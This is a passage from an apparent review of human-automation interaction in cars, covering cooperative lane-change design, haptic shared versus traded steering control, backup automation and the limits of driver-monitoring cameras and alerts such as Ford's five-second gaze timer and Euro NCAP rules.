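| Check the space alongside | Yes | Usually, by looking over the shoulder | A clear sign that the space is occupied |
| Spot a car far behind | Not beyond 60 m | Usually, in the mirror | Enough notice for the driver to look |
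| Judge how fast it is closing | Yes, within 60 m | Poorly | A warning if the gap is closing too fast |
| Steer across | Yes | Yes | A signal when the movement begins |
| Abandon the manoeuvre | Yes, if it has detected the problem | Yes, if watching | One action that cancels the lane change and leaves the lane centring on |

The problem is in the third and fourth rows. The car can measure closing speed but detects the other car too late, while the driver can see it early, but as a small shape in a mirror whose speed is hard to judge. The analysis suggests combining their abilities, perhaps by having the driver check the mirror and approve each lane change.

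Carsten and Martens would reject that as the main safeguard. They call it highly dangerous to offer a lane change without checking for fast traffic from behind, even when the driver has requested it, because people expect a function they can switch on to work. They also say that designers should never use a confirmation step to make the driver compensate for the system's deficiencies. Their case is strong, because a button press doesn't show whether the driver has checked, and a driver who has approved a hundred safe lane changes has little reason to keep checking. The driver is useful as an additional check, but the manufacturer needs to fit longer-range sensors or restrict the function to traffic in which 60 metres is enough.

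Drivers are ambivalent about being asked to take part in an automated car's decisions. The abstract of *Design and evaluation of cooperative human-machine interface for changing lanes* (2022) suggests that taking part in an automated manoeuvre can improve their understanding of the system. In a comparison of four designs, though, drivers preferred the two that did not require them to make a critical decision about changing lanes. Of the other two, they trusted the one that let them check the next lane before it went ahead (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) more than the one that overtook unless they pressed a button within six seconds (level 6). These preferences do not show which design would help drivers notice more approaching cars.

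The analysis also barely covers timing, which is critical to this manoeuvre. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) criticises such methods for being static or qualitative, and proposes simulating how people and robots coordinate from moment to moment. A designer of the imaginary car would at least have to check that the announcement, the driver's look in the mirror and the refusal all fit in the time available.

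### Interface principles for automated cars

Carsten and Martens based their principles for car interfaces on the work of Klein and colleagues. They set six goals, each of which serves at least one of the team requirements. They borrow from Johnson and colleagues in asking for interfaces that are observable, predictable and directable. They add timeliness, because a driver who has been out of the loop needs information earlier than one who has been watching with hands on the wheel.

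| Goal | Example of a design that serves it | Team requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the car can do and is doing | A sound as well as a symbol whenever steering or speed control switches off | Observability |
| Trust it the right amount | No activation on roads where it works badly | Predictability |
| Pay the right amount of attention | Checks on hands and eyes, with unpleasant consequences for ignoring the road | The agreement about who does what |
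| Avoid surprises | A countdown to a takeover, with the reason for it | Predictability and timeliness |
| Feel comfortable | At higher levels of automation, a preview of the next manoeuvre | Observability and predictability |
| Find it easy to use | The same symbols in every make of car, and few modes | Common ground and directability |

Some of these goals conflict. A detailed view of the traffic can reassure someone in a Level 3 car, but at Level 2 it draws the driver's eyes from the road, so Carsten and Martens want much sparser displays at Level 2. They also want the whole look of the display to change whenever the driver's responsibility changes between controlling the car, only monitoring it, and doing neither. A driver could notice that change more easily than a new icon.

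Cars compare worst with aircraft in establishing common ground between human and automation. Airline pilots train on each type they fly, while a motorist can collect an unfamiliar rental car and be on a motorway ten minutes later. Carsten and Martens found that the switches for similar Level 2 functions varied considerably between manufacturers in the cars they reviewed. They wanted an independent body to choose the best designs and make them standard, and warned that this would get harder the longer it was delayed.

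Their most contentious proposal is that the car should sometimes direct the driver. They argue that a car may need to limit or ignore a driver's action when it detects that the action will lead to danger. An example might be the full press of the accelerator before the Katy crash. However, MCAS on the 737 MAX overrode pilots because of a faulty sensor. A car should overrule its driver only where it is much more likely than the driver to be right, and that is difficult to establish for the rare situations in which overruling would matter.

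### Tool or teammate?

Critics accept much of this advice but object to calling the machine a teammate, partly because a machine cannot really make an agreement. It has no goals of its own to set aside, and nobody can hold it to account for breaking the agreement. Klein and colleagues largely conceded this in 2004, writing that no automation that existed or was in prospect could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They thought machines might eventually join a team as a young child or a novice can, with a literal understanding and little ability to anticipate.

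Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and disagrees with Johnson and colleagues by name. "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners," he writes. He wants designers to think of elevators, cameras and surgical robots, which are highly automated but leave people feeling that they are operating them. In his view, thinking this way keeps it clear that people are responsible, and encourages designers to use what computers do well instead of making them imitate colleagues. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) sums up his alternative as the "supertool", and contrasts its predictable results with the way talk of teammates can blur responsibility.

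Shneiderman also worries about overtrust, and cites the name "Autopilot" as an example. Manufacturers might encourage it too if they present a car as a partner, because people expect a partner to mention problems and to help when they are in trouble. The drivers who watched their Volvo run into a balloon car had expected much the same from their car.

A defender of the team approach can reply that none of the engineering depends on the machine having intentions. A designer can require a car to warn the driver before its automated steering cuts out without believing that the car has promised anything. Shneiderman's recommendations are also close to those of Johnson and colleagues. He wants high automation together with high human control, which amounts to directability, and he criticises Boeing for leaving MCAS out of the manual, which is a failure of observability. He also shares some of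 Carsten and Martens's willingness to restrain people, since he lists "excessive human control" as a danger and approves of devices that stop drunk drivers from starting their cars.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which is about military systems, argues that machines are not people and cannot be trustworthy in the way people are, but that opaque and unpredictable systems are no longer simple machines either. It proposes that people act as handlers for these systems, using judgement and care. Johnson and colleagues' example of a blind person with a guide dog fits this proposal. The person and the dog depend on each other, and the person must be able to direct the dog, but nobody would hold the dog responsible for an accident.

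The two sides therefore disagree more about language than about what to build. Designers can use the team requirements as a checklist while manufacturers avoid calling the car a partner when they address customers. The studies of names and briefings suggest that such descriptions change what people expect, which supports Shneiderman's warning as advice about marketing. The warning is weaker as an objection to interdependence analysis, because drivers never see that analysis.

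### What the experiments show

Experiments on human-AI teams give only modest support to the idea of automation as a teammate. *AI-teaming*, a 2024 review by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, reports that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination, communication and trust. People tend to overestimate the AI at first and then lose trust in it, and the teams frequently perform worse than expected because people and machines understand each other poorly. We would expect these problems if people and machines lacked common ground, but they could also mean that machines make poor teammates however well they are designed.

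Results are better for machines that adjust how much they do. Jessica Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 on automation that shifts work between people and machines in industrial settings. This automation reliably reduced people's workload and moderately improved performance. However, a driver approaching a hazard cannot wait for such a shift to finish, as a factory operator usually can.

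It is doubtful how much of this applies to cars. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 53 papers and sorted most of their experiments into five types of team. The most common arrangement was one person and one AI playing a game to win. None of the experiments listed involved driving on a road. The closest used Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football. Hughes and Habli question whether findings transfer between the types, let alone to other settings.

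Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they read 86 papers in full for *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*. Based on titles and abstracts, 74 had looked like direct evidence about people working with AI, but 36 of those were not. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output. When a paper leaves this out, readers cannot tell whether a team failed despite good observability or for lack of it.

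Studies of cars that talk come closer to the driver's situation. Feng reviews research on assistants that can hold a conversation, explain a manoeuvre or prepare a driver to take over. On a test track, Cockram and others (2026) found that talking with an assistant based on a large language model changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but did not establish whether they took over any better. In a 2021 study by Colley and others, people gave better ratings to some ways of presenting information in a takeover request, but did not become measurably more aware of the situation.

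An automated system's agreeable manner can hide a misunderstanding. In a 2024 study by Stampf and others, passengers negotiated with an automated car that refused to break the speed limit. They rated it favourably, but some still tried to get round the refusal. Feng also raises the possibility that good route advice could make people trust the same voice too much about driving, though nobody has yet shown this.

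What a car says in conversation can also act as an agreement. If it says "you can continue reading", the driver will reasonably take this as permission to stop watching the road, whether or not its software can intend to give it. The manufacturer then has to make sure that the car can drive safely until the driver has had time to put down the book. Feng warns that software which generates its own wording could change that permission by accident, since a paraphrase may sound more certain than the original. She wants researchers to test whether drivers using such assistants understand the situation and act in time, and to count the seconds the conversation takes.

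## Sharing control, trading it, or holding automation back

The driver of a Level 2 car remains responsible for the driving the car does, however well the car communicates. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues watched twelve people use Tesla's Autopilot on English roads for about 40 minutes each. Eleven drove hands-free for more than a minute at a time, and four were wrong at some point about whether Autopilot was on. One of them wanted to see if the car would take an exit. With hands hovering by the wheel, the driver nudged it and switched Autopilot off without noticing, so for a moment nobody was steering. When the car didn't take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said "Don't worry, I had a handle on it".

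Researchers have proposed three ways to keep drivers from becoming half-engaged like this. The driver and the car could steer at the same time, which Sheridan and Verplank called sharing control in 1978. They could take turns, which is trading control. Or carmakers could keep the driver in charge until a car can manage without one. A car can combine the first two. For example, a driver may share steering with a lane-keeping system while trading control of speed with ACC.

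### A wheel that both can turn

Haptic shared control, from the Greek for touch, works through forces on the controls. The car's software calculates a target angle for the steering wheel, and a motor pushes the wheel towards it. In the simplest version, the motor's torque is

T = K(θ_car − θ)

where θ_car is the target angle, θ is the angle at which the driver is holding the wheel, and K is the gain, the torque for each degree of difference. Suppose the gain is 0.3 newton metres per degree and the target is 10 degrees to the left. A driver who holds the wheel straight feels a pull of 3 newton metres. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is like a weight of 1.6 kilograms hanging from the rim.

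The driver's arms act roughly like a spring, with a stiffness K_d that pulls the wheel towards the angle the driver wants. Ignoring the wheel's own tendency to straighten, it settles where the two torques cancel:

θ = (K·θ_car + K_d·θ_driver) / (K + K_d)

This is an average of the two angles, weighted by stiffness. The table shows the result when the car's target is 10 degrees and the driver wants to go straight.

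| Gain K (N·m per degree) | Pull if the driver holds the wheel straight | Wheel angle with relaxed arms (K_d = 0.3) | Wheel angle with tensed arms (K_d = 2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 N·m | 2.5° | 0.4° |
| 0.3 | 3 N·m | 5° | 1° |
| 0.9 | 9 N·m | 7.5° | 2.5° |

With a low gain, the driver can easily override the car's steering but may barely feel its guidance. The car steers almost by itself when the gain is high, so the driver has to steer hard against it to correct a mistake. Averaging the two steering inputs can also be worse than following either one. If the car steers left around an obstacle and the driver steers equally hard to the right, the inputs cancel out and the car hits the obstacle.

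Frank Flemisch and colleagues at NASA proposed a horse and rider as the model for this relationship in 2003. A horse can follow a path and avoid a tree without instructions, while the rider feels through the reins what it is about to do and can tighten them to take more control. Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, in *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, describe a prototype called H-Mode that puts this into practice. The driver holds a stick with sensors that measure grip:

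- A firm grip selects "Tight Rein", in which the driver steers and the car might supply about 30% of the steering.
- A light grip selects "Loose Rein". The car does most of the steering, and the driver chooses manoeuvres with small movements, such as a push to the left to change lanes.
- Letting go selects "Secured Rein", in which the car drives alone, but only on roads approved for it.

If the car is heading for an obstacle and the driver does nothing, the stick ticks, then vibrates and pushes back. Finally the car disconnects the driver's control and avoids the obstacle itself.

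Loose Rein is close to Norman's proposal in *The Human Side of Automation* that drivers should decide where to turn and how fast to go while the automation works out exactly how much to steer and brake. Twenty people tried H-Mode in a simulator and were most comfortable with Loose Rein, rating it 6.1 out of 7. Their average rating for knowing which mode they were in was 5.35, but the standard deviation was almost two points, so some must have been unsure. Baltzer and colleagues collected opinions and did not compare H-Mode with another system, so the trial cannot show whether it makes driving safer.

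### What shared steering achieves

Haptic steering helps drivers keep to their lane, though the gain is often small. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites a simulator study in which drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with haptic steering and 8.7 centimetres without it. On a wider road in another study, haptic steering reduced the distance from 23 centimetres to between 14 and 16. Avoiding obstacles matters more for safety. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) reports a 2011 experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers 1.4 seconds from an obstacle hit it 15.2% of the time with haptic steering and 21.2% of the time without it.

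Drivers may lose some of the benefit of haptic steering by going faster. In the narrow-road study, they averaged 113.3 km/h with haptic steering and 105.7 km/h without, which gives the car about 15% more energy in a crash. Gradually weakening the guidance above a certain speed prevented the increase in speed.

The main argument for sharing the wheel is that drivers cope better when the automation fails. In a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and others, the automation failed silently just before a curve. Drivers with haptic steering stayed in their lane, while everyone who had let the car steer went off the road. But drivers can depend too much on haptic steering as well. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 study by Petermeijer and others in which continuous steering support left drivers complacent afterwards.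 Support that acted only when the car strayed beyond set limits avoided this, probably because drivers still had to do the ordinary steering.

Few experiments have directly compared sharing control with trading it. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 people repeatedly overtake slower traffic on a simulated two-way country road. The car held 50 km/h and the participants controlled only the steering. In half of the automated drives, they shared the steering with the car. In the other half, they traded control with it by applying more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, which gave them full control until they had eased off for a second and the car began to take it back. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

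People reacted much sooner when they were sharing control, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also needed less peak force and had more time left before a collision, though that difference was smaller, at 0.35 standard deviations. George and colleagues used different signals to time reactions in the two conditions, so the faster reactions are harder to interpret than the extra time before a collision.

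George and colleagues had expected shared control to produce less conflict between the driver's torque and the car's, but they found no difference between the two designs. The more conflict there was, the less participants felt that the car understood them. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and they tested basic versions of both designs, with no takeover requests. They had also warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed on every drive, each of which lasted less than two minutes. The experiment therefore shows how the designs compare for people who expect trouble, but not for owners whose cars have worked reliably for months.

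### Six pitfalls and the case for taking turns

The 2022 paper by de Winter and colleagues grew out of a debate that its three authors had held in front of students for ten years. It starts with six pitfalls of automation that all three agree on. Abbink then argues that trading control causes these pitfalls and that sharing it would largely solve them, while de Winter argues for trading.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Case for sharing | Reply |
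|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of situation and mode awareness | The driver loses track of the traffic or of what the automation is doing | The driver feels the automation working | Forces can be too weak to feel, so the driver may not know whether it is on |
| Deskilling | Manual skill fades | The driver keeps steering | Guiding people's movements can hamper learning |
| Unbalanced workload | Long boredom, then sudden overload | The work stays steady | Warnings to hold the wheel add work |
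| Behavioural adaptation | The driver uses up the safety gain, for instance by speeding | Designers can anticipate it | A speed limiter would prevent speeding outright |
| Misuse | The driver relies on the automation too much | The driver feels its limits and cannot let go | Serious crashes of this kind are rare, and engineers learn from them |
| Disuse | The driver leaves useful automation off | Correcting the car does not switch it off | Opposing forces annoy drivers, who then switch it off |

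The evidence for deskilling is weaker than its place in such lists suggests. In a 1958 experiment, people practised keeping a model aircraft level and pointed straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off course, then stopped for one or two years. They were worse when they returned but recovered in about 15 minutes. That would be quick enough for a driver who decides to drive manually for an afternoon, but too slow for one who must avoid a lorry immediately. De Winter and colleagues found only correlational evidence linking automation itself to deskilling. In one study, for example, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, but the two groups flew different aircraft.

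De Winter's main objection is that sharing control brings only small benefits, in tasks that machines already do better than people. If the goal is to stay in the centre of the lane, there is no need to involve a person. Keeping people in the loop also keeps their errors there. He supports this with a 2020 simulator experiment by Bhardwaj, Lu and others on swerving to avoid a pedestrian. The automation either steered correctly, did nothing, or steered into oncoming traffic. Using those results, he worked out what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into traffic in the other 1%:

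- 10 collisions if the automation had sole control;
- 55 if the driver shared control with strong guidance;
- 228 if the driver shared control with weak guidance.

Sharing control helped drivers resist the automation's mistakes, but it also let them resist its correct actions. The 99% figure is an assumption, and the calculation covers only real emergencies, so it leaves out the additional crashes a system would cause by swerving when nothing is there. If the system made 45 such swerves into traffic for every 1,000 emergencies, and drivers sharing the wheel could stop them all, automation alone would do no better than strong guidance.

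Abbink would exclude emergency systems from the comparison, because they act only at the last moment and nobody drives in a way that relies on them. De Winter says this excludes the counterexample. But the two positions are compatible in practice, since a car can share ordinary steering with its driver and still brake by itself when a crash is imminent. Abbink also accepts trading control once automation is reliable enough for carmakers to take responsibility while it is on. He objects to trading control with a driver who stays responsible throughout.

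Petermeijer, who closes the debate, hypothesises that the choice depends on how complex the surroundings are. He expects trading to work well on a motorway in slow traffic, where a car can often request a takeover early and stop safely if nobody responds. In more complicated traffic, the car cannot predict how much warning it will be able to give, and a driver who is already steering can correct a mistake at once. In a crowded city centre, even shared control may have to give way to manual driving. On a test track, he and others found that drivers passing close to a parked car preferred sharing control to trading it, even though sharing meant pushing against the wheel.

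Petermeijer also notes that little evidence shows physical involvement keeps a driver's mind on the road. Experiments with hands on the wheel have had conflicting results. In the Volvo test-track study, drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who did not. But Cabrall and colleagues found a difference when people supervised simulated automation that failed to detect a fallen tree. Of the 13 people with their hands off the wheel, 10 did nothing, compared with 2 of the 13 with a hand on it. Both groups looked away from the road about three-quarters of the time, so a hand on the wheel seems to have helped people act without making them more attentive. At a second obstacle a minute later, two people in each group failed to respond.

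### Waiting for the cliff edge

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, would avoid both sharing and trading control for any complex task that still needs a person's supervision. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, the driver stays in active control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability. Human involvement then ends all at once, instead of decreasing in steps through Levels 2 and 3. This is close to Norman's earlier advice to make automation either less capable or more capable.

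By 2015 Norman had changed his mind about introducing automation slowly. *Automatic Cars Or Distracted Drivers* (Norman, 2015) argued that automation was imperfect but improving, while drivers were getting more distracted as screens and phones multiplied. More than 30,000 people a year were dying on American roads, and he wrote that automated cars would still be a huge improvement if they killed 10,000 to 20,000 a year instead. Young and Stanton take the argument seriously, citing a 2017 analysis by Kalra and Groves which found that introducing automated cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years.

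Young and Stanton argue that carmakers can use the same sensors and software to help drivers without replacing them. Part of the case for adaptive cruise control (ACC), their example, was that more than a quarter of road collisions were rear-end crashes, which suggests that drivers have trouble judging how fast they are closing on the car ahead. ACC 's solution is to take over control of speed, but carmakers could instead use its radar to show drivers the gap and closing speed, or to warn them when they get too close. A cheaper remedy might be to make the backs of cars easier to judge, as the high-mounted brake light did. Young and Stanton make an exception for functions that need no supervision, such as stability control and safety systems that stay in the background until needed.

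The argument that automation saves lives mostly supports cars that need no driver. Norman still called it impractical to expect drivers to stay ready to take over, and the deaths he compared were in fully automated cars. Crash records show no clear benefit from partial automation beyond what warnings and emergency braking provide, so holding it back would probably lead to few extra deaths, though many drivers would miss the convenience.

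The weak part of the cliff-edge principle is its requirement that automation be perfect. Young and Stanton expected that automation would need several decades to drive with no human fallback. Waymo's cars already do so in some cities, and they crash much less often than human drivers. But they do still crash, so the principle, taken literally, would keep them off the road. It makes more sense to require that a car's safety never depend on a passenger taking over, and that the car be safer than a human driver where it operates.

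The principle also would not end human supervision altogether, because developers need people to watch the cars they are still testing. Abbink notes that the major developers of driverless cars had to stop operating during the Covid-19 outbreak because their test drivers could not come to work. Test drivers can also stop watching, as happened in the Tempe crash.

### The car as the driver's backup

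Partial automation normally makes the person the backup for the machine. Cabrall and colleagues tested the reverse, in which the person drove and the car took over if an eye-tracking camera detected that the driver had looked away for too long. They randomly assigned 91 students to seven groups in a desktop simulator. Two groups supervised automation, four drove with different forms of backup, and one drove without automation. Everyone also repeated numbers shown on a laptop beside them. In each drive, which lasted under three minutes, a fallen tree and then a stalled motorcycle blocked the road, and the automation failed to detect either.

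Drivers with the backup looked away from the road 54% of the time, about as much as those driving without automation (53%), while those supervising the automation looked away 75% of the time. Supervisors did not respond to 16 of 52 obstacles, while drivers with the backup failed to notice or try to avoid 3 of 102. This comparison is rough because Cabrall and colleagues used steering and brake records for the supervisors but an experimenter's judgement for the other drivers.

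Drivers with the backup hit 45 of the 102 obstacles, while those without automation hit none of 24. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of the collisions to faults in their system and 19 to drivers who tried to avoid the obstacle but could not get control back from the car. Because of a programming mistake, drivers had to look at the road for four seconds, instead of the intended two, before the car returned control. The motorcycle appeared about two seconds ahead, so a driver who looked up as it appeared could be locked out until after the crash. The experiment shows that a backup can keep people driving, but also that they must be able to override it immediately if it can make mistakes.

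Cabrall and colleagues also compared two rules for when the backup should take over. Under the first, it took over whenever the driver was distracted. Under the second, it did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something that its sensors had detected. The second rule reduced the time under automatic control from 56% to 17%. When the display showed the backup's status, drivers rated their satisfaction at 6.3 out of 10 under the second rule and 3.9 under the first.

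Cabrall and colleagues concluded that the second rule was no less safe, because drivers spent no more time off the road under it. However, they hit 33 of 50 obstacles under the second rule, compared with 12 of 52 under the first. The faults make these figures hard to interpret, and the first rule slowed the car more often, which may have helped. Still, the figures don't support the claim that the second rule is equally safe.

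For half of the drivers with a backup, the display did not show when the backup was active, and they believed they were driving an ordinary car. The idea was that people cannot rely too much on help they don't know about. Hiding the backup made no significant difference to how often drivers looked away, but under three minutes is little time for reliance to develop. Hiding it also removes the feedback Norman asked for, which drivers need to understand why the car doesn't respond when they turn the wheel.

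### Changing the division of work during a drive

Adaptive automation adjusts how much the car does as conditions change. A car's SAE level is a poor guide to this, since it stays the same when the driver switches features on and off. *DEV*, short for driver, environment and vehicle, is a proposal for an adaptive system that continually estimates all three. In it, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, give the driver and the car a deficit between 0 and 1, the share of the driving task that each is currently unable to do. For surroundings of a given complexity, they combine the two:

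cumulative deficit = driver's deficit + car's deficit − 1

If a tired driver has a deficit of 0.3 and the car has a deficit of 0.4, the result is −0.3, so together they have ability to spare. If the driver starts reading messages and the driver's deficit rises to 0.8, the result is +0.2. Together they can no longer do the whole task, and the car should already have acted, for instance by making a safety stop.

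The formula assumes that the driver and car cooperate perfectly, as Halin and colleagues acknowledge. It can be badly wrong if they have the same weakness. Suppose each can do 60% of the task, but neither will notice a stopped vehicle because the car's sensors miss it and the driver is looking at a phone. The formula gives −0.2, which indicates that they are safe, but they would hit the vehicle. A working system would need to track which parts of the task each can do, much as an interdependence analysis does. Nobody has established how to measure the complexity of the surroundings, and Halin and colleagues leave open how the car should choose between sharing and trading control.

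An adaptive car also has to return control gradually enough for the driver to cope. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) models drivers in the first seconds after a handover, using data from sensors on the wheel and pedals of a full-scale simulator. A car might use such a model to set how much steering help to keep giving during those seconds.

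A more basic danger is that a distracted driver who is given more automation has less reason to pay attention, so their attention may fall further and the car may take over still more. Halin and colleagues warn that raising the level of automation can make drivers less involved. One way to break the cycle is to make the extra help inconvenient. The backup that Cabrall and colleagues tested slowed the car whenever it took over, which gave drivers a reason to look up. But drivers covered about a fifth less road under the stricter rule than under the other, and an owner might switch such a system off.

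## Driver monitoring cameras and alerts

Driver monitoring systems add a second control loop, in which the car observes the person who is supposed to be supervising it. A sensor measures something about the driver, such as where they are looking, and software compares the measurement with a limit. If the measurement crosses the limit, the car alerts the driver with lights, sounds or vibrations. The alerts get stronger if the driver doesn't respond, and some cars eventually slow to a stop or lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

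A driver monitoring loop can control only what its sensor measures. Many cars measure torque, the twist that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. Torque doesn't show whether the driver is watching the road, and a weight attached to the wheel can produce the same torque as a hand. After crashes involving earlier Level 2 cars, the NTSB urged six carmakers that relied on torque alone to find a better method.

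The usual alternative is a camera pointed at the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of the head and eyes and assigns it to a gaze zone, such as the windshield, the instrument panel, the central screen, a side window or the footwell. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, only looking at the windshield zone counts as attentive.

Cameras detect a head turn more easily than an eye movement made with the head still. Test engineers call the first an "owl" movement and the second a "lizard" movement, and Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) scores them separately. Dark sunglasses, a low hat or a hand at the top of the wheel can block the camera's view of the eyes. Euro NCAP accepts this if the car alerts the driver within ten seconds that monitoring has stopped working.

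### Ford's five-second timer

While BlueCruise is on, the Mach-E's software times how long the driver looks away from the windshield. The NTSB describes what happens if the driver keeps looking away.

| Stage | What the car does |
|---|---|
| After 5 seconds | Shows a visual alert on the instrument panel, and adds a chime unless the driver is already looking at the panel |
| 3 seconds later | Adds the chime if the first alert was only visual |
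| If the driver still looks away | Sounds a continuous alert and adds vibration |
| Last step | Brakes to 10 km/h if it can see the lane lines and no vehicle is ahead, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lines |

The weakness of the five-second timer is that a single reading of the driver's gaze on the windshield, lasting at least 0.2 seconds, normally resets it. A driver who repeatedly looks at the central screen for 4.5 seconds and then at the road for 0.3 seconds has their eyes off the road about 94% of the time (4.5/4.8). The car never alerts this driver because the timer never reaches five seconds. At 70 mph, the car travels about 140 metres during each look at the screen.

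The reset also magnifies the effect of the camera's mistakes. Suppose the software judges the driver's gaze five times a second and, at random, misreads 2% of off-road readings as on-road. A driver who looks away for five seconds has only about a 60% chance of getting an alert, because a single wrong reading among the 25 restarts the timer. Real errors probably come in clusters, so the true figure would differ, but a rule that lets one reading cancel all the earlier ones needs a very reliable camera.

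A quick reset does help avoid unnecessary alerts. A driver preparing to change lanes may look back and forth between the road, the mirrors and the side window, and a stricter timer could trigger an alert during these checks.

### Adding up the glances

Other methods keep track of earlier glances. Euro NCAP's 2026 rules treat a driver as distracted after a single look away of three to four seconds, with the carmaker choosing the exact limit, or after repeated shorter glances that total 10 seconds within any 30-second period.

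AttenD, an algorithm that Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström developed at the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, instead uses a buffer that holds two seconds of attention. The buffer drains while the driver looks away and refills while they look at the road. The algorithm counts the driver as distracted when the buffer is empty. The full version allows extra time for glances at the mirrors and speedometer. The table shows when each method would first react to three repeated glance patterns, using a simplified version of AttenD whose buffer refills as fast as it drains.

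| Pattern | Time with eyes off the road | Ford's timer | 10 seconds within 30 | Two-second buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 s away, 0.3 s back | 94% | Never | 10.6 s | 2 s |
| 1.5 s away, 0.4 s back | 79% | Never | 12.4 s | 2.8 s |
| 1 s away, 1 s back | 50% | Never | 19 s | Never |

Euro NCAP's limit on single looks would catch the 4.5-second pattern sooner, during the first look. The 1.5-second pattern is the better test of accumulated time looking away, because no single look is long enough to break a three-second limit. It also resembles what the San Antonio driver did just before his crash. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's cumulative limit. Ford's software rated him attentive throughout the last five seconds.

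The two accumulating methods give different results for a driver who looks away half the time. In the buffer method, a one-second look at the road fully offsets a one-second look away, while the 30-second window still counts the time spent looking away. It is hard to say which is right without knowing what the driver takes in during a one-second look at the road, which depends on the traffic.

A system that adds up glances away from the road also needs a rule for when to reset the count. According to the NTSB, the previous version of Euro NCAP's protocol reset it after a two-second look at the road. If that clears the count completely, a driver could use up 9.9 seconds in glances of just under three seconds, look ahead for two seconds, and start again. With returns of 0.3 seconds between the glances, their eyes would be off the road about 77% of the time. The July 2026 version requires a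 look long enough for the driver to "fully interpret the road situation", with no fixed duration. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), the carmaker declares how long that is, which largely determines how strict the rule is.

### A phone in front of the windshield

Even with a well-designed timer, alerts can fail if the camera assigns the driver's gaze to the wrong zone. The NTSB tested this at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, in November 2024, after the Philadelphia crash, in which the driver had probably been holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had a test driver copy the crash driver's position in a stationary Mach-E while an external display showed which zone the software chose.

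The driver looked at markers just above and just below the bottom edge of the windshield zone, each at least 2.6 inches from it. The camera's gaze estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, or about 2.6 inches at the distance of the windshield, so it was fair to expect correct results for these markers. He also looked at a phone on top of the wheel, where the camera couldn't see it, or at a marker on the wheel when there was no phone.

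| Where the driver looked | No phone | Phone held horizontally | Phone held vertically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the wheel, or the phone on it | Instruments | Windshield | Windshield |
| Windshield, left and right | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Below the windshield, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Below the windshield, left | Instruments | Switched between instruments and windshield | Instruments |

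The software handled nearly all the markers correctly but got the phone wrong in both orientations. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. It estimates where the driver is looking, and a phone held in front of the road is in almost the same direction as the road, so a driver could read messages there indefinitely without an alert.

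This test used only one driver, who was three inches taller than the woman in the crash. It shows that the error can happen, but not how often it happens on the road.

Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol gives points for detecting phones in several high positions, including the upper left and right of the steering wheel. But it excludes phones held up against the view through the windscreen in the central area in front of the driver. The NTSB's test driver held his phone close to that area. A car could therefore earn full marks for detecting phone use and still miss a phone held there.

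### What alerts achieve

A driver usually only has to look up or touch the wheel to satisfy an alert, and drivers can learn to do just that, as some Tesla drivers did in the IIHS's month-long study. The San Antonio driver received two alerts for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. He looked back at the road afterwards, but only for fractions of a second.

The alerts may still have helped in these cases, since nobody knows how the same drivers would have behaved without them. But a camera cannot directly measure what a driver expects, and even an alert that makes drivers look up may not correct a wrong belief, as with the Volvo test-track drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at.

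Alerts also have to overcome the appeal of doing other things while the car steers. Research reviewed by the NTSB found that drivers do more non-driving tasks, and look away from the road for longer, with Level 2 automation on than when driving by hand. Drivers using one carmaker's newer system, which could steer continuously for longer than its older one, did considerably more of these tasks than drivers using the older system. A carmaker that improves its automated steering may therefore need better monitoring just to keep drivers as attentive as before.

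Every alert takes some of the driver's attention, even when it is unnecessary, and stricter limits produce more unnecessary alerts. Seeing Machines' *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) explains that a carmaker may want to allow drivers more time to look at a mirror than at the central screen. But the two can be so close together in the camera's view that some systems cannot tell them apart. Those systems have to apply the same three-second limit to both, so they interrupt drivers who are checking their mirrors. Seeing Machines sells driver monitoring technology and benefits if carmakers want more accurate cameras, but the problem it describes is real.

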